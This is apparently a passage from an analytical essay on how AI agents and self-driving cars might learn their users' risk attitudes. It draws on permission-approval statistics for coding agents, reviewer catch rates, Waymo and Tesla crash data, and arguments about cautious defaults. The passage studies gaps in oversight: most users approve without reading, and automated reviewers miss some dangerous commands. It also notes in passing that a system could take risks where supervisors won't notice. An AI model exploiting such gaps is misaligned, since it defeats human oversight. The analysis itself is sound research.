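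To measure a supervisor's attention, *a*, we need situations that anyone watching would stop. Testers can stage some in a simulator. If the supervisor stops only 20% of them, *a* is about 0.2.

Another drawback of penalising takeovers is that a system can avoid the penalty by taking risks where the supervisor is unlikely to notice them, instead of driving more safely.

### Approvals in coding agents

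Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. This doesn't mean that they found 93% of the commands acceptable. If they approved 80% of requests without reading them and accepted only 65% of the rest, the approval rate would be the same:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.93

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they could be demanding when they paid attention. If they would also reject 39% of the commands they read, they were reading about 1 request in 13. They probably read more than that, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger and most commands are routine.

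Anthropic also had an outside company test attention more directly. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. If everyone who read the command would have refused, about 86% did not read it. Real users may be more careful because they have their own projects to protect, although the testers knew they were being evaluated.

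The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. People's willingness to accept a dangerous command is unlikely to have changed that much within one session. Fading attention is a better explanation, and an analyst who treated every approval as a considered choice would mistake it for a growing willingness to take risks.

An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped 15% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second supervisor can add much less than its own catch rate suggests.

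Many users have stopped reviewing commands one at a time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, so the approval rate covers only the people who still see them. In the earlier study, Anthropic found that newer users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking in advance to watching and correcting. But interruptions are poor evidence of caution. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and none of the five most common reasons was explicitly about danger.

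Developers increasingly set the threshold themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the 7 denials, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Sessions stopped for a human roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

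This reviewer approved 99% of requests, even more than the human users of Claude Code. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so its high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean it was careless. To judge any reviewer, we need to know how many of the requests were dangerous as well as how many it approved.

The choice of a filter is itself evidence of how much risk a developer accepts. Anthropic measured a fast filter on its own and with a slower second check:

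| Filter | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic chose to add the second check. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the fast filter alone would have blocked about 780 more harmless actions for each extra dangerous one it stopped. The choice makes sense if letting through a dangerous action does less harm than 780 unnecessary blocks. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure is 7,800. So we can't infer how cautious Anthropic was from this choice without knowing how common it thought dangerous actions were, which is the same problem as with a driver's gap. The 17% estimate is also rough, because it comes from only 52 real cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

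### Automated vehicles

The largest body of evidence about driving without a supervisor in the car comes from Waymo, whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its cars' crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
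| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Kusano, Scanlon and others at Waymo, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and the cities get little snow. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58. Differences in driving conditions could hardly explain a gap that large, so this is strong evidence that the system is safer than the average driver on these roads.

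Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths alone. Its fleet has now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

The crash rates also don't show the highest risk that Waymo would accept, because a company willing to accept twice as many crashes could have the same record. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, which it judges separately before releasing new software.

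Tesla's records are harder to interpret. Its robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash. With only 14 crashes, the underlying average could plausibly be from 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

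Fortune concluded that Tesla's cars crashed about eight times as often as human drivers, who it says crash once every 500,000 miles. This is probably a large overestimate. National data on Waymo's site show about one police-reported crash per 540,000 miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual vehicle is in one about every 304,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.6 police-reported crashes in 800,000 miles. Robotaxi companies must also report very minor contact, while people don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the human figure from 2.6 to at most 6.6, so Tesla's cars may have crashed only about twice as often as human drivers. Driving on city streets could explain some of the remaining difference.

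The 14 crashes are those that neither the software nor any monitor prevented. To estimate what the software would have done alone, we would need to know how often the monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

Tesla has since run cars without monitors, which avoids this problem, but the records are still short. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes two crashes in Texas between mid-June and mid-July 2026 in which another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Even a fleet that crashed once every 57,000 miles would have a 37% chance of driving 57,000 miles without a crash. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers the company's newer driverless taxi, which had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Without the distance driven, this count can't show whether the Cybercab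 is safer than the earlier cars.

A car with nobody inside may still have a remote supervisor. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous commentator Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports.

Privately owned Teslas have a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three fatal crashes with the system engaged, using partly redacted federal records. Because of the redactions, the public can't tell whether the software made a mistake that the driver missed, the driver made a mistake, or neither could have prevented the crash.

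Tesla's safety statistics can also leave out the worst crashes. They rely on cars sending data after a crash, and Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Some of the apparent safety margin may therefore come from missing data.

Changes in where people use the system also affect the crash rate. Motorhead reports that the share of supervised miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If crashes are four times as likely per mile off highways as on them, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 9% even if neither the software nor its supervisors had changed.

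### Copying a user's attitude to risk

Even if we could measure a user's caution perfectly, we would still have to decide whether an AI system should copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to get good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk and perhaps offer several options, as investment firms offer conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

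Which is better depends partly on why people's risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, they seem to have lost nothing. But if they also care about not having their savings gambled, they have lost something despite the win. A proxy suits the second view. Even on the first view, the client can object that the gamble was a bad bet when the adviser made it.

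An agent could also take a middle course, copying its user within limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust. Limits are easiest to justify when the user is reckless. For example, a self-driving car should not cut across lanes of traffic just because its owner used to.

Clatterbuck and colleagues see real advantages in a proxy learning about its user from observed behaviour. An investment agent that reads someone's trading history doesn't depend on their memory, can see what else they could have bought, and learns from the same kind of choice it will have to make. But it may miss the reasons for a trade, or infer that the user rejected investments they never looked at. Unread permission requests cause a similar error, because the agent infers a preference from a choice the user never really made.

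They also warn against using only behaviour that turned out well. To address gaps in the data, they suggest combining observation with questions, such as how satisfied the user was with a trade. Outcome bias could affect the answers, so the agent should ask before the result is known. It should also ask what the user thought the chances were, to avoid mistaking pessimism for caution.

Asking people how willing they are to take risks in general can also help. In a study of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude to risk. But a single underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation in risk attitudes, so an agent that learned from someone's investments could still misjudge how cautiously they want to be driven.

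### Defaulting to caution

An agent that doesn't know how cautious its user is could assume the user is very cautious. Buchak, who proposed the risk function, defends a rule of this kind. Unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In Buchak's example, a driver discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to arrive late because of the repair.

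Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An adviser who keeps a bold client's money in bonds may leave them without a comfortable retirement. Assuming that losses matter more is already a form of risk aversion, so the rule can't be a neutral way of choosing a default.

The gap model shows how far ordinary expected value supports the rule. Suppose a system knows the true danger but not whether its user has a caution of 1 and would want a gap of 39.1 metres, or a caution of 10 and would want 62.1 metres. On the model's scale, the longer gap would cost the first user $14 per trip, and the shorter gap would cost the second $67. If the system must choose between these gaps, it should choose the longer one whenever the chance that the user's caution is 10 exceeds about 17%.

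The system doesn't have to choose one of them, however. The loss in the model rises in proportion to caution, so the best gap under uncertainty is the one for the average caution:

| Chance that the user has a caution of 10 | Average caution | Best gap | Gap under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 45.5 m | 62.1 m |
| 50% | 5.5 | 56.2 m | 62.1 m |
| 100% | 10 | 62.1 m | 62.1 m |

Uncertainty therefore justifies some extra caution without any special rule, but usually less than Buchak's rule requires. This argument needs a limit on what counts as reasonable as much as Buchak's does. If the system gives a 1% chance to a caution of 1,000 and a 99% chance to a caution of 1, the average is about 11 and the best gap is 63.1 metres, so a remote possibility would determine how it drove for everyone.

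Caution also gives up more expected gain when a system makes the same kind of decision many times. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept 100. The average gain is $125 per flip (they give $250, which is the difference between the two amounts), and the chance of losing money over 100 flips is only about 7%. An agent that learned its user's caution from single choices and applied it to each of the 100 flips would give up $12,500 on average. The low chance of loss depends on the flips being independent. If one flaw in a model could make thousands of copies fail together, repetition would not average the risk away, and caution would be worth much more.

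A cautious default can make a system less safe if people turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by restrictions switch to a mode without them. By Anthropic's figures, the fast filter alone stops 93.4% of dangerous actions, and adding the second check lowers this to 83%. If the extra interruptions from the fast filter alone drove more than about 11% of use into a mode with no filter, that setting would stop fewer dangerous actions overall than the filter with the second check.

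The cautious action isn't always obvious. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so we don't know whether the software had stopped to avoid some other danger. But a system that stops whenever it is uncertain can put its passengers and the people behind them at risk.

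The danger to other people on the road is a stronger reason to limit what a user can choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user so averse to being late that their car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. The car copies its user's risk aversion perfectly but endangers everyone else. In the gap model, if a crash also costs a stranger $10,000, the best gap for a user with a caution of 1 rises from 39.1 to 46.1 metres, whatever the user prefers.

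Caution can also delay strangers. If each extra metre delays the driver behind as much as the user, the best gap falls back to 39.1 metres. But a delay and an injury may deserve different treatment even if they are assigned the same value, especially when the person at risk never agreed to the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A stranger gains nothing from the minutes one user saves, but may gain from a rule that lets everyone follow at the same distance.
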